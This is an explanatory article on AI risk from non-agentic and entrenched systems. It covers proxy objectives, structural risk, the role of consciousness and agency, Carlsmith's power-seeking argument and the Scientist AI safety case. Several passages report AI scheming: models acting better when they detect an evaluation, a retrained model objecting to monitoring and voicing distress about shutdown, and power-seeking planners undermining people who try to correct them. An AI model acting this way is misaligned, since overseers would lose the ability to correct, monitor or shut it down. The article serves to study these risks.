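# Existential and structural risk from powerful AI systems that are not agents and become entrenched

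## What agency, misspecified objectives and entrenchment mean

Many accounts of how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe describe a machine that makes plans, resists shutdown and gathers power. But systems that only rank, score or predict already influence which posts people read and which borrowers get loans, and institutions build their routines around these systems. Researchers disagree about whether such a system, given the wrong objective, could permanently harm humanity as a whole. Part of the disagreement arises because they use the same words to mean different things.

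American health systems rely on commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes of extra care, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes how these scores often rank people by how much their treatment will probably cost. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports that one such score predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. Yet equally sick Black patients were less likely to get a place, because poorer access to care had kept their costs down. The programmes have limited room, so a hospital that stops using its score must find another way to choose patients.

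### Consciousness, agency and optimising power

The health score optimises but does not plan, and there is little reason to think it has experiences. People who discuss dangerous AI often conflate these three properties.

Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience. A system has it if there is something it is like to be that system, a definition that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the philosopher Thomas Nagel. The same survey notes that abilities such as spatial orientation can in principle occur without experience. In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, VanRullen (2025) represents intelligence and consciousness as separate axes, so a system could advance far on one without changing on the other.

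An agent, or agentic system, acts over many steps to bring about an outcome, using a model of the world to choose its actions. Agency is different from intelligence. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) describes agency by how fixed a system's preferences are, how far it operates without human help, and whether it keeps pursuing a goal when its first approach fails.

Optimising power is the capacity to hit a small target. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to count it in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Take all possible outcomes and rank them by some ordering of preferences. Count those that are at least as good as the outcome the system reached. Then:

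optimising power in bits = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

A result that one random draw in a million would match counts as about 20 bits. Suppose a feed ranker, the software that orders posts on a social media page, must fill ten places from 1,000 candidate posts. There are nearly 10³⁰ possible sequences, so finding the single best one by the ranker's own measure counts as about 100 bits. To do this, the ranker only has to score each post and sort the list.

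That number seems too large for sorting a list. An early commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that the measure mostly tracks the size of the space of possibilities, and the example supports this objection. Yudkowsky himself conceded that nobody can calculate exact values for most real problems. Still, the formula takes the ordering of preferences as an input, so the result is the same whether or not the preferred outcome was worth achieving.

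*Selection vs Control* further divides optimisation into two kinds. A selection process scores candidates and keeps the best. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, steers through a single course of events in which each move affects what can happen next. A feed ranker mostly selects, so it is a good example of a non-agentic optimiser, meaning a system that selects outputs scoring high on some measure but makes no plans of its own about the wider world.

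### Three questions that test for agency

One can judge how agentic a system is by asking whether it models the world, chooses steps toward an outcome, and acts without approval.

| System | Does it model the world? | Does it choose steps toward an outcome? | Does it act without approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scorer | Barely: it links applicants' records to past repayment | No: it gives one number per applicant | Depends on the lender |
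| Feed ranker | In part: it predicts how users will react | Mostly no: it orders the posts at hand | Yes: nobody checks each feed |
| Chess engine | Yes, but only the board | Yes, many moves ahead | Yes, within a game |
| Software agent of 2026 | Yes: code, tools, test results | Yes, over long tasks | As far as its user permits |

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) grades how systems model outcomes, from association, through intervention, to counterfactuals. A credit scorer reaches only the first level, association. It detects that certain records tend to go with default, but it does not model how a refusal would affect the applicant.

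Tool AI only answers, predicts or recommends, and leaves action to people. A bank is using tool AI if a loan officer reads an applicant's score and decides whether to lend. If the bank's software instead turns away everyone below a cut-off, the system is no longer tool AI, though the code that computes the score may be identical.

The feed ranker is also hard to classify. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, discuss the possibility that optimising for engagement leads a system to shift its users' preferences. A ranker trained on users' behaviour over months might come to favour posts that change what people click on later. That would look somewhat like choosing steps, even if no part of the software represented a plan.

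A chess engine passes all three tests, but since it can act only on a chessboard, nobody fears it. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a chess program agentic because it moves reliably toward checkmate whatever the opponent does, and they deliberately leave aside how it works internally. Agency on its own is therefore little evidence of danger.

Given a bug report, a software agent can search the code, write a change, run the tests and try again when they fail. Some of these agents ask permission before each command, and others run unattended. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) would call that a difference in autonomy, which it separates from agency. The third question is included here, though strictly it may not be about agency, because it determines whether a person can check an output before it takes effect.

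*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats autonomy as one of several dimensions of agency. It compares seven definitions of an AI agent. The broadest, from a standard textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, including a thermostat. The paper proposes grading systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality, instead of classifying them simply as agents or non-agents.

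A system can get a high grade on one dimension of agency and a low grade on another. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, gets 3 for autonomy but only 1 for efficacy. The chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 gets a lower grade than AlphaGo for autonomy and a higher one on every other dimension. Waymo's driverless car gets 4 for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity but 2 for generality. A language model's grade can also change when someone connects it to new tools. *Active Inference* (2026) similarly objects to ranking autonomy on a single scale, because autonomy has many aspects.

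Some AI systems only advise, so they affect the world solely through people who read their outputs and act on them. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme, such a system can still reach 4 out of 5 for efficacy if its influence is comprehensive enough.

### Wrong targets and lasting losses

A misspecified objective is a target that leaves out or distorts something its makers or the public care about. Misspecification often comes from using a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, such as clicks for satisfaction. The health score used cost as a proxy for need. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who uncovered the problem, estimated that removing the distortion would raise the Black share of patients who get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, figures that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also reports. According to *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive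 models and its pilot application*, cost-based scores affect tens of millions of patients. But the evidence comes from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out, and Obermeyer's team later developed a fairer and more accurate version.

An objective can seem misspecified even when its designers made no mistake. Since 2018 Britain has matched donated livers to adult patients nationally, using a score meant to find the person most likely to benefit, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*. A scheme could instead put first the patients in most urgent need, or those likely to live longest after a transplant, according to the charity British Liver Trust. A score that serves one of these aims perfectly will look misspecified to someone who cares more about another.

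Some predictions also change the outcomes they predict, which is called performative prediction. If a lender charges borrowers with low credit scores higher interest rates, more of them may default, and the scores will seem to have been right.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen trace the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 work and stress that it covers stagnation, unrecoverable collapse and dystopia. Permanence is central to the definition, and Grey and Segerie use "catastrophic" for disasters that hit roughly a tenth of the world's people but still allow recovery. Permanent disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of influence over its own future, even if people survive. A large survey of AI researchers covered it together with extinction, and *Large language models put existential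 risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reused the survey's wording to question 241 language models.

VanRullen defines existential risk from AI much more narrowly, as the threat from a system with both the capability and the objective, direct or indirect, to eradicate humanity. A feed ranker could hardly qualify. This definition nearly settles whether catastrophe needs an agent, before any evidence is considered.

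Entrenchment is the state in which removing or changing a system has become very difficult, though still possible. It can have ordinary causes. A national waiting list depends on the British liver score, so the health service could not withdraw the score without agreeing on another rule. Patient groups can still press for changes. In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), they asked for independent experts to review the algorithm and complained that the weight it gives to each variable is unclear.

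Lock-in is extreme entrenchment that cannot realistically be reversed. Grey and Segerie's examples of existential outcomes include a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. People living under it might see exactly what was wrong and be unable to change it.

### Accident, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, found the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents too narrow. In misuse, someone uses a system unethically, for example to fake a video for political ends. In an accident, a system behaves in ways nobody intended, as when a driverless car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to look at earlier causes, which they called structure. Structural risk comes from how a technology changes incentives and institutions, rather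 than from a single accident or misuser.

Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. The trains worked as their designers intended, but their interlocking timetables pushed governments toward fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, which on one disputed reading helped cause and widen the war.

The practical test is whether the risk would drop if one person behaved differently. If it would hardly change, the surrounding conditions need examining. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that, after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving.

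AI systems affect the society around them and are affected by it. AI that tracks missiles and submarines better could make nuclear states fear losing their ability to retaliate and tempt them to strike early, even if no AI took part in the fighting. Outside pressure can also make an AI system less safe. An Uber test car that killed someone in 2018 had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency brake. They worried that a car that braked too readily would compare badly with competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive.

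*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats that as partly an accident and partly a structural failure. It advises against asking what share of existential risk is "structural", since structure is mainly a way of looking at a risk. But it also describes some scenarios that need neither malice nor incompetence, in which capable, well-meaning people gradually hand control to AI because they would otherwise fall behind competitors. Negligence is also hard to classify, and a commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* placed it between accident and misuse.

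Entrenched systems with bad objectives are mainly a structural risk. Nobody misused the health score, and it predicted costs as intended. Choosing cost as the target looks like an ordinary design error, and the corrected version shows that engineers could repair it. But repairing one product leaves other cost-based scores in use, and hospitals must still ration places somehow. By the avalanche test, the risk therefore comes more from these surrounding conditions (the slope) than from the design error in one product.

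Later classifications include such cases under various names. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, but concentrates on the first two, partly because structural risks often each need their own remedy.

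### Four questions that divide the views

The oldest dispute is over whether an AI system must be an agent to be dangerous. Some hold that systems without goals are safer and that the danger lies with agents, such as those Joseph Carlsmith describes, which seek influence for strategic advantage. Others think a system that pursues the wrong objective well is dangerous even if it isn't an agent, given enough power and reach. A third group doubts that people will be able to choose tools over agents for long. Grey and Segerie expect tools to become agents, because customers pay for results and systems that can adapt their own plans do better at complex tasks.

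People also disagree about whether societies will correct the harm. Optimists expect people to notice a damaging system and change it, as Obermeyer's team did on a small scale. Others think competition and delegation could weaken human influence through many small losses, sometimes called accumulative risk, without any AI seeking power.

The last question is whether the loss can be permanent. Someone could deny this while accepting that badly aimed systems do great damage and that institutions find them very hard to remove. They would be describing a disaster, perhaps a long one, but not an existential catastrophe.

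## Whether a dangerous AI would have to be conscious

Many people assume that a machine would have to become conscious before it could threaten humanity. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, call this a misconception. But the assumption has a serious defence, which the American philosopher John Searle used to argue that people need not fear intelligent machines turning on them.

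### Searle's argument from motive

Searle's *What Your Computer Can't Know* (The New York Review of Books, 9 October 2014) reviewed *Superintelligence*, in which Nick Bostrom warned that computers far more intelligent than people might destroy humanity. The review draws on a thought experiment that had already made Searle famous. He imagines himself alone in a room, following a program for answering Chinese characters that people slip under the door. His answers convince the people outside that a Chinese speaker is in the room, but he understands no Chinese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle concluded that a program can make a computer appear to understand language but cannot produce real understanding.

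In the review, Searle took a similar view of computation. A person who adds 2 and 2 really calculates, whether or not anyone else interprets it that way. A pocket calculator only passes through a series of electrical states, which count as addition only because people interpret them that way. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, was not conscious of anything, so in his view it had not literally played chess.

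Searle then applied this argument to the fear of a superintelligence with malicious motives. He argued that the malice would have to be real, and that nothing without consciousness has real motives, so a computer cannot set out to destroy anyone. He accepted that a person could program robots to kill every human they recognised, but said the intention would be the programmer's. He also accepted that behaviour without consciousness is enough for many purposes, such as flying aircraft or driving cars.

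In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Levine presents the argument that a computer won't rebel because, like a table, it wants nothing. He also raises an objection that Searle did not directly address, that consciousness might emerge once information processing becomes complex enough. Levine doubts this because a mouse can feel fear and desire and his laptop apparently can't.

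Searle did not think that only living tissue could be conscious. An artificial heart pumps blood without being made of muscle, and he thought an artificial brain might likewise be conscious if it reproduced whatever causes consciousness in real brains. A computer simulation of a brain would not be conscious, just as a computer model of a heart pumps no blood. The blog post *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017) takes this part of the review more seriously than the part about calculators, which it treats as more or less a quibble over words. Nobody knows how much of the brain's biochemistry is essential, so Searle's reassurance applies to computers that run programs, but perhaps not to every machine that people might build.

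### Russell's program

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines someone checking whether a program threatens humanity. They analyse the code and find that, when run, it will form and carry out a plan that destroys the human race, much as a chess program forms and carries out a plan to beat its opponent. If they then learned that the running code also creates a form of consciousness, Russell says, their prediction should not change, because it is based on the code.

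The example works equally well in reverse, which counts against Searle. Someone who learned that the destructive program was *not* conscious would have no reason to relax. Searle could still deny that the program had a motive, but it would be just as dangerous.

Searle's argument depends on the premise that a machine will harm people unprompted only if it wants to. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, rejects that premise in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). An invasive species can drive its competitors to extinction without hating them, by being better at seizing limited resources. MIRI also points out that Bostrom explicitly left consciousness out of his definition of superintelligence, in passages that Searle's review does not mention. Hibbard (2014) argues in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't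 Know"* that self-driving cars can endanger people whether or not they are conscious, which is why Google worked so hard to make its cars safe.

Part of the disagreement is about what words mean. Searle uses "agency" and "intelligence" for things that only a conscious being can have, so for him no ordinary computer is an agent. Deep Blue is an agent, at least within a chess game, by tests that leave out experience. A commenter in Forumite's online discussion *Searle vs Bostrom* (2022) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who suggested avoiding the problem by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. He argued that systems whose outputs looked superintelligent would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

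Even deception may not require consciousness. Grey and Segerie distinguish consciousness from situational awareness, which researchers test by checking whether a model can report facts about itself and recognise its circumstances. A model could detect an evaluation and behave better until it ended, without experiencing anything.

None of this proves that unconscious machines will cause a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) agrees that dangerous behaviour does not always require malevolence, but argues that anyone predicting catastrophe must still explain how the behaviour would do serious harm, why the safeguards would fail and why nobody could recover afterwards.

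Russell's example also depends on the reader having already worked out what the program will do, which is rarely possible with a large trained system. Someone who cannot predict a system's behaviour might learn something about it from hearing that the system is conscious, if conscious systems tend to behave differently from unconscious ones. So consciousness could still matter as evidence about behaviour, or as a cause of abilities and attitudes that affect it.

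### Two indirect links between consciousness and risk

In a paper that first appeared in November 2025 and was revised in May 2026, VanRullen accepts Russell's conclusion as a first approximation. He illustrates his view with a diagram, not based on measurements, in which existential risk rises with intelligence but does not change with consciousness. To support this view, he imagines a method that could make an AI system conscious without changing its abilities. If the method were applied to a system with roughly the abilities of a mouse, the system would become conscious but no more capable, and it is hard to see how that would create an existential risk.

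VanRullen thinks people confuse intelligence with consciousness because more intelligent animals seem to have richer inner lives, so they expect AI to become conscious as it becomes more capable. Even if the two are distinct, they might affect each other in practice, and he describes two ways this could change the risk.

Consciousness might lower the risk through empathy, since a system that could feel pain might be more reluctant to cause it. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano has called computers without this capacity "sociopaths", and VanRullen knows of at least two companies that promote artificial consciousness partly as a safety measure. VanRullen himself says only that consciousness could conceivably lower the risk. Empathy towards humans may also require other abilities, such as modelling other minds. Humans are conscious and often empathetic, yet they built nuclear weapons, so consciousness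 does not guarantee safety.

The other possibility, which VanRullen calls "conscious supremacy", is that the algorithms that produce consciousness are also necessary for some advanced abilities, such as general reasoning or monitoring one's own thinking. If so, the risk would be higher, and companies competing to build more capable AI would end up building conscious AI, whether they meant to or not. The most dangerous systems would be conscious, but they would be dangerous because of their abilities.

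The main way consciousness could be a practical requirement for a dangerous AI is if the system needed those advanced abilities to cause a catastrophe and could not have them without being conscious. MIRI conceded in 2015 that nobody could rule this out. The hypothesis predicts that unconscious systems will eventually stop improving, but that is difficult to test. If AI keeps improving, either the hypothesis is wrong or the systems have become conscious, and no accepted test can show which. Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, considers the direct question of whether AI can be conscious intractable for now, because scientists have no generally accepted theory of consciousness.

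Conscious supremacy would also matter little for the systems this debate often overlooks. A health score or a feed ranker already affects millions of people without general reasoning or any ability to monitor its own thinking. If such systems can cause a catastrophe, they presumably don't need whatever consciousness might add.

VanRullen notes that both links could hold at once, in which case advanced AI would always be conscious and its empathy would keep people safe. He calls this "probably wishful thinking".

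Mistakes about consciousness carry risks too. VanRullen worries that people might mistreat a conscious AI because they think it feels nothing, and so give an otherwise harmless system a reason to turn on them. People might also become attached to an unconscious system because they wrongly believe it is conscious, which could make it harder to retire.

### Building AI that is hostile to consciousness

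If consciousness could cause problems, engineers could try to build AI systems without it. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (Hoel, 2026) proposes neural networks designed to resist becoming conscious. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.

Since nobody knows which theory of consciousness is correct, Hoel tries to design systems to which almost no theory could apply. He treats a theory as a function that takes data about a system and predicts what, if anything, the system experiences. Most theories need data about a system's internal workings, such as its feedback loops or how it learns. A lookup table has hardly any internal workings. It finds the entry that matches an input and returns the stored output.

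Only a theory based purely on behaviour could count a lookup table as conscious, and Hoel argues that such theories fail. Scientists test a theory of consciousness by comparing its predictions with what subjects do and report. If the predictions are based on those reports, the predictions and reports can never disagree, so no experiment could show that the theory is wrong. Hoel concludes that a lookup table has about as little potential for consciousness as a system that seems intelligent can have.

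A lookup table big enough to hold a conversation would be astronomically large, so Hoel suggests moving existing networks part of the way toward one, for example by training shallower networks to imitate them or by replacing some of their calculations with stored results. Engineers could also try to prevent a network from binding information into a unified experience, or remove the parts that are necessary for consciousness according to popular theories. One such part is a "global workspace", which shares selected information across a whole system. Hoel reports that Anthropic's researchers disabled much of what they identified as a workspace in the model Claude. This had little effect on its command of language but made its multistep reasoning worse.

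That result fits VanRullen's suggestion that consciousness and capability may depend on some of the same machinery. It suggests that qualiaphobic designs could perform somewhat worse, which companies competing on performance may not accept. It doesn't show that Claude is conscious. Hoel acknowledges that the drawbacks of such designs are unknown. He also accepts that some consciousness might remain, so his methods wouldn't strictly prove its absence.

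Hoel's main argument for safety is moral. Many philosophers regard consciousness as the basis of moral status, so a provably unconscious AI could not claim that its own welfare mattered, and would have no self-centred moral reason to resist being shut down or changed. Hoel is especially concerned about a "utility monster", the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a being whose welfare counts for so much that it outweighs everyone else's. An AI that thought it was conscious and tried to maximise total welfare might conclude that it should replace humanity. Hoel points out that the AI could reach this conclusion without malfunctioning, by following its moral principles correctly.

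But this argument depends mostly on whether the AI believes it is conscious. An unconscious AI that wrongly thought it was conscious could reason its way to replacing humanity just as easily as a conscious one, and a conscious AI might accept being shut down if it wrongly thought it was unconscious. Hoel recognises this and says that most of the benefits of a qualiaphobic AI appear only if it has good reason to believe it is not conscious.

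Some experimental evidence suggests that such beliefs, or at least such claims, affect the preferences a model states. In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, to say that it is. According to the summary in *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), the model began to object to people monitoring its reasoning, express sadness about shutdown and ask for more autonomy, although the training text mentioned none of this. The effect was smaller in two other models. But the retrained models stayed cooperative on practical tasks, so the experiment is better evidence about stated preferences than about dangerous behaviour. Chua and colleagues take no position on whether any of the models is conscious.

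Hoel thinks it may be fairly easy to give AI systems a justified belief that they are not conscious. He cites a study in which Kaiser and Enderby asked several small models many questions about their own sentience (*No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience*, 2026). The models said they were not sentient, and methods for detecting untruthful answers found no sign that they were lying. But Chua and colleagues changed GPT-4.1's answer by retraining the model. A belief that training can reverse seems a fragile safeguard, particularly for models that anyone can download and modify.

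The moral argument also leaves out a common reason for expecting AI to resist shutdown. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligent system would want to keep running because being switched off would defeat almost any aim it had. A system trying to cure a disease or win a war could follow that reasoning even if it was certain that it felt nothing. Hoel admits that an unconscious AI might resist shutdown for some greater good, and that deception and human misuse would remain problems. His proposal would remove one motive for conflict with people, perhaps an important one.

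### Planning without experience

A dangerous AI therefore need not be conscious, unless conscious supremacy turns out to be true. But the arguments for this mostly concern systems that plan. Russell's program forms a plan and carries it out, and MIRI describes an AI that becomes steadily better at planning. VanRullen measures intelligence by "an agent's ability to achieve goals", a definition from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, so agency is part of what his intelligence axis measures.

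Russell's program would have the same plan even if it were not conscious. If it had no plan, it would behave differently, and his example gives no reason to expect the same result in that case. It is therefore still an open question whether a system that only scores or ranks would be safer.

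## The view that the danger comes from agents and that systems without goals are safer

Many researchers would expect most of the danger to disappear if Russell's program had no plan. They think a catastrophe requires a system that pursues a goal, and that people could build very capable AI that doesn't pursue one.

### Why a planning system is harder to correct

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) focuses on systems that combine advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It has agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans, guided by a model of the world. It has strategic awareness if that model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what the system would gain from having power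 over people and its surroundings.

A chess engine plans very well but has no strategic awareness, because its model leaves out the operator who can switch it off. A system that also modelled operators, money and electricity could work out that controlling them would help with almost any objective, even if it did not value power for its own sake.

This matters most when people discover a mistake and try to correct it. Carlsmith describes the damage from a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown as passive. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or to avoid the people cleaning it up. A strategically aware planner with the wrong objective would have a reason to undermine anyone who tried to stop it, and might succeed permanently if it were capable enough.

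Carlsmith's argument has six premises, each assuming the ones before it. The first three are that it becomes possible to build such systems by 2070, that people have strong incentives to do so, and that safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive. The last three are that some of the unsafe systems seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage, that nearly all of humanity permanently loses power, and that this loss is an existential catastrophe. In April 2021 he put the chance that all six are true at about 5%, a figure he called highly unstable, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

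He also says that this is only one way in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe. His argument is a reason to fear strategic agents, but it doesn't show that other systems are safe. People can also defend a harmful system that cannot defend itself. For example, a hospital that relied on the American health score to fill a programme might have opposed the score's removal.

Some people justify the fear of intelligent agents by pointing out that the fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans, who are more intelligent. Carlsmith finds this analogy suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can decide what kind of AI to build.

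### Understanding without agency

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, wants people to build AI systems without agency. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, each of which is a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Someone with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed, may be very intelligent and still have almost no way to affect the world. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

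They claim that an AI system needs all three to escape human control in the ways they fear, so removing any one would prevent most such cases. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, keeps the intelligence but is meant to have no goals, and its only action is to report a probability.

This is quite a strict test for having no goals. A classifier that only learns to match its data has no preference in this sense, but one that gives double weight to one class does. A feed ranker that picks posts to get clicks would presumably count as somewhat goal-directed, even though it makes no plans. So the claim that systems without goals are safer doesn't automatically cover every system that isn't an agent.

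The claim that systems without goals are safer does not apply to today's chatbots either. A language model that has only learned to predict text has no goal of its own, according to Bengio and colleagues, but it imitates people, who have many. Companies then train it further to give answers that people approve of, which adds a goal.

One of Scientist AI's two parts is a world model, which produces theories about what causes what and gives more weight to those that are short and fit the observations. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its initial weight, so ten extra bits cut it about a thousandfold. Bengio and colleagues expect this penalty to count against any theory with a hidden agenda, because the agenda would take extra bits to describe.

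An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories. Suppose one theory gives a 90% chance that a new drug will harm patients, and an equally good theory gives 0%. Ordinary training might settle on either theory, but the average is 45%, high enough to make a doctor cautious. The machine keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder for a plan to persist from one answer to the next.

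Bengio and colleagues expect agents to become more dangerous as they grow, but expect Scientist AI to become safer, because more computing power should bring its answers closer to the correct average. They want scientists to use it for research, and also want it to check the actions that other AI systems propose.

### Training a predictor that has no stake in the outcome

LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, published a formal safety case for the design in July 2026. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about the component that gives the probabilities. In the title, "disinterested" means that the predictor has no stake in what its predictions bring about.

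The training data would consist of statements that are definitely true. Direct measurements, outputs of computations and proven theorems can go in as facts. Almost everything else goes in as a record that someone said something. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society said in 2025 that the Earth accelerates constantly upward, and the predictor would have to work out separately whether that is true. This favors explaining what people write over imitating it. If a text expresses a wish to survive, the predictor should treat the wish as a fact about the author.

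The target of training is the set of probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from this dataset:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here P₀ is the reasoner's starting view, Dₙ is the fixed dataset, y is the statement in question, and x is its context. The predictor's loss, or training error, is zero only if it matches these probabilities on every question. The probabilities can still be wrong about the world if the data are poor. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it aims at these probabilities regardless of the effects of its answers.

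Under the safety case, engineers keep the consequences of the predictor's answers out of the training signal. If they rewarded the predictor for what happened after people read its forecasts, training would favour forecasts that steered events toward the rewarded outcome. This could happen even if they rewarded only accuracy, because one way to forecast well is to make the world easier to forecast. The safety case also rules out saving several versions of the predictor and keeping whichever makes the fewest errors in use, because this could cause the same problem.

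The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers. Engineers may also add what happened after a forecast to later training data, as they would any other observation.

Bengio and colleagues express the requirement mathematically as a symmetry. If two futures are equally likely from the starting point, swapping their labels should make no difference to training. They illustrate this with a marker that moves randomly left or right, but more often in the direction the predictor rates as more likely. A predictor with the right symmetry cannot steer the marker from both sides toward a chosen point on the right, because its mirror image would have to steer toward the left. It could still steer the marker toward the centre, which is its own mirror image. The researchers acknowledge this gap, and also that outsiders would find the symmetry hard to test from a predictor's answers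 alone.

The requirement also restricts what companies can do. A company that replaced its predictor whenever a rival version had a better record with customers would be selecting by consequences, even if its training code followed every rule.

### What the theorem proves

Training involves chance because it usually starts from random settings. The safety case therefore puts an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if it raises the log-odds of some specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). The comparison assumes that the predictor works behind a guardrail, which withholds any answer that it predicts would raise the log-odds of harm too much.

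Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let C be the most by which training can multiply that share. Then, at every stage of training:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If no more than one predictor in a billion were dangerous in any band, and training multiplied that share by at most 1,000, the probability would be no higher than one in a million. These figures are invented because nobody can calculate the real ones. The proof is short, because the overall probability is an average across the bands and so cannot exceed the highest value in any of them. Showing that C and R are small is harder, and Bengio and colleagues offer arguments for it but no proof.

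They expect C to be small because nothing in training points toward the dangerous predictors, and R to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot causes severe harm only if its guardrail wrongly approves 100 risky messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given one of those errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

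But such errors are rarely independent. A predictor that wrongly treated growing dependence on a chatbot as harmless could make all 10,000 errors because of that one mistake. Bengio and colleagues don't assume independence in the theorem, and they accept that R could be much larger if the harmful errors hardly affected the training loss. If the data supported the mistake, the predictor would not qualify as dangerous under the theorem, which defines danger by the ideal reasoner's probabilities rather than the true ones.

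A hidden planner could also form inside the network without anyone intending it. Bengio and colleagues reply that it would have to reveal itself in its explanations or make the same kind of coordinated errors, so C × R already covers it. That is reasonable, but it makes their argument depend even more on C and R, which nobody can measure. Researchers could show that R is too large by finding dangerous predictors, but failing to find any would not prove that R is small.

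The safety case also assumes that the starting view and the data are neutral, meaning that nobody selected them to steer the answers. It further assumes that a perfectly honest predictor, used with its guardrail, would be safe over the whole period of use. Checking each answer doesn't establish this, because many individually acceptable answers could add up to something unacceptable.

As of July 2026 this design had not been built. Bengio and colleagues list what the software that prepares the data must do, but they have no finished algorithm for it. Their plan requires training the predictor from scratch, because an existing language model would already imitate people. According to the 2025 proposal, researchers had tried the main mathematical methods only on short theories in narrow fields. In the experiment described on LawZero's *Research* page, researchers tested existing language models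 rather than a Scientist AI predictor. The models could often detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity.

### When two opposite forecasts are both accurate

Performative prediction, in which a forecast affects the outcome it predicts, makes it harder to separate predicting from acting. Imagine a bank that is sound but could not repay all its depositors at once. A widely trusted AI system announces the probability that the bank will fail this year. If it announces 2%, depositors stay calm, and the risk is 2%. If it announces 99.9%, they rush to withdraw their money, and the risk is 99.9%.

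Log loss is a common measure of forecasting error. It equals −ln(q), where q is the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened, so lower is better. The expected losses are:

| Announced risk | Calculation | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −(0.02 × ln 0.02 + 0.98 × ln 0.98) | about 0.098 |
| 99.9% | −(0.999 × ln 0.999 + 0.001 × ln 0.001) | about 0.008 |

Normally, an honest forecast has the lowest expected log loss. If the risk stayed at 2% whatever the system announced, a forecast of 99.9% would have an expected loss of about 6.8. Here the announcement changes the risk, and the alarming forecast has about a twelfth of the calming one's expected loss because it makes the outcome almost certain. A self-fulfilling forecast of 0.1% would have an equally low expected loss.

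A predictor free to choose its forecast by accuracy would therefore choose the one that leads to collapse over the 2% forecast. This outcome doesn't require planning, either. Suppose a regulator tests two simple models, neither of which has goals, on 100 such banks each and keeps the one with the lower total loss. The first model always announces 2%. About two of the banks it was tested on would fail, and its total loss would be about 10. The second always announces 99.9%. Nearly all the banks would fail, but its total loss would be less than 1, so the regulator would keep it.

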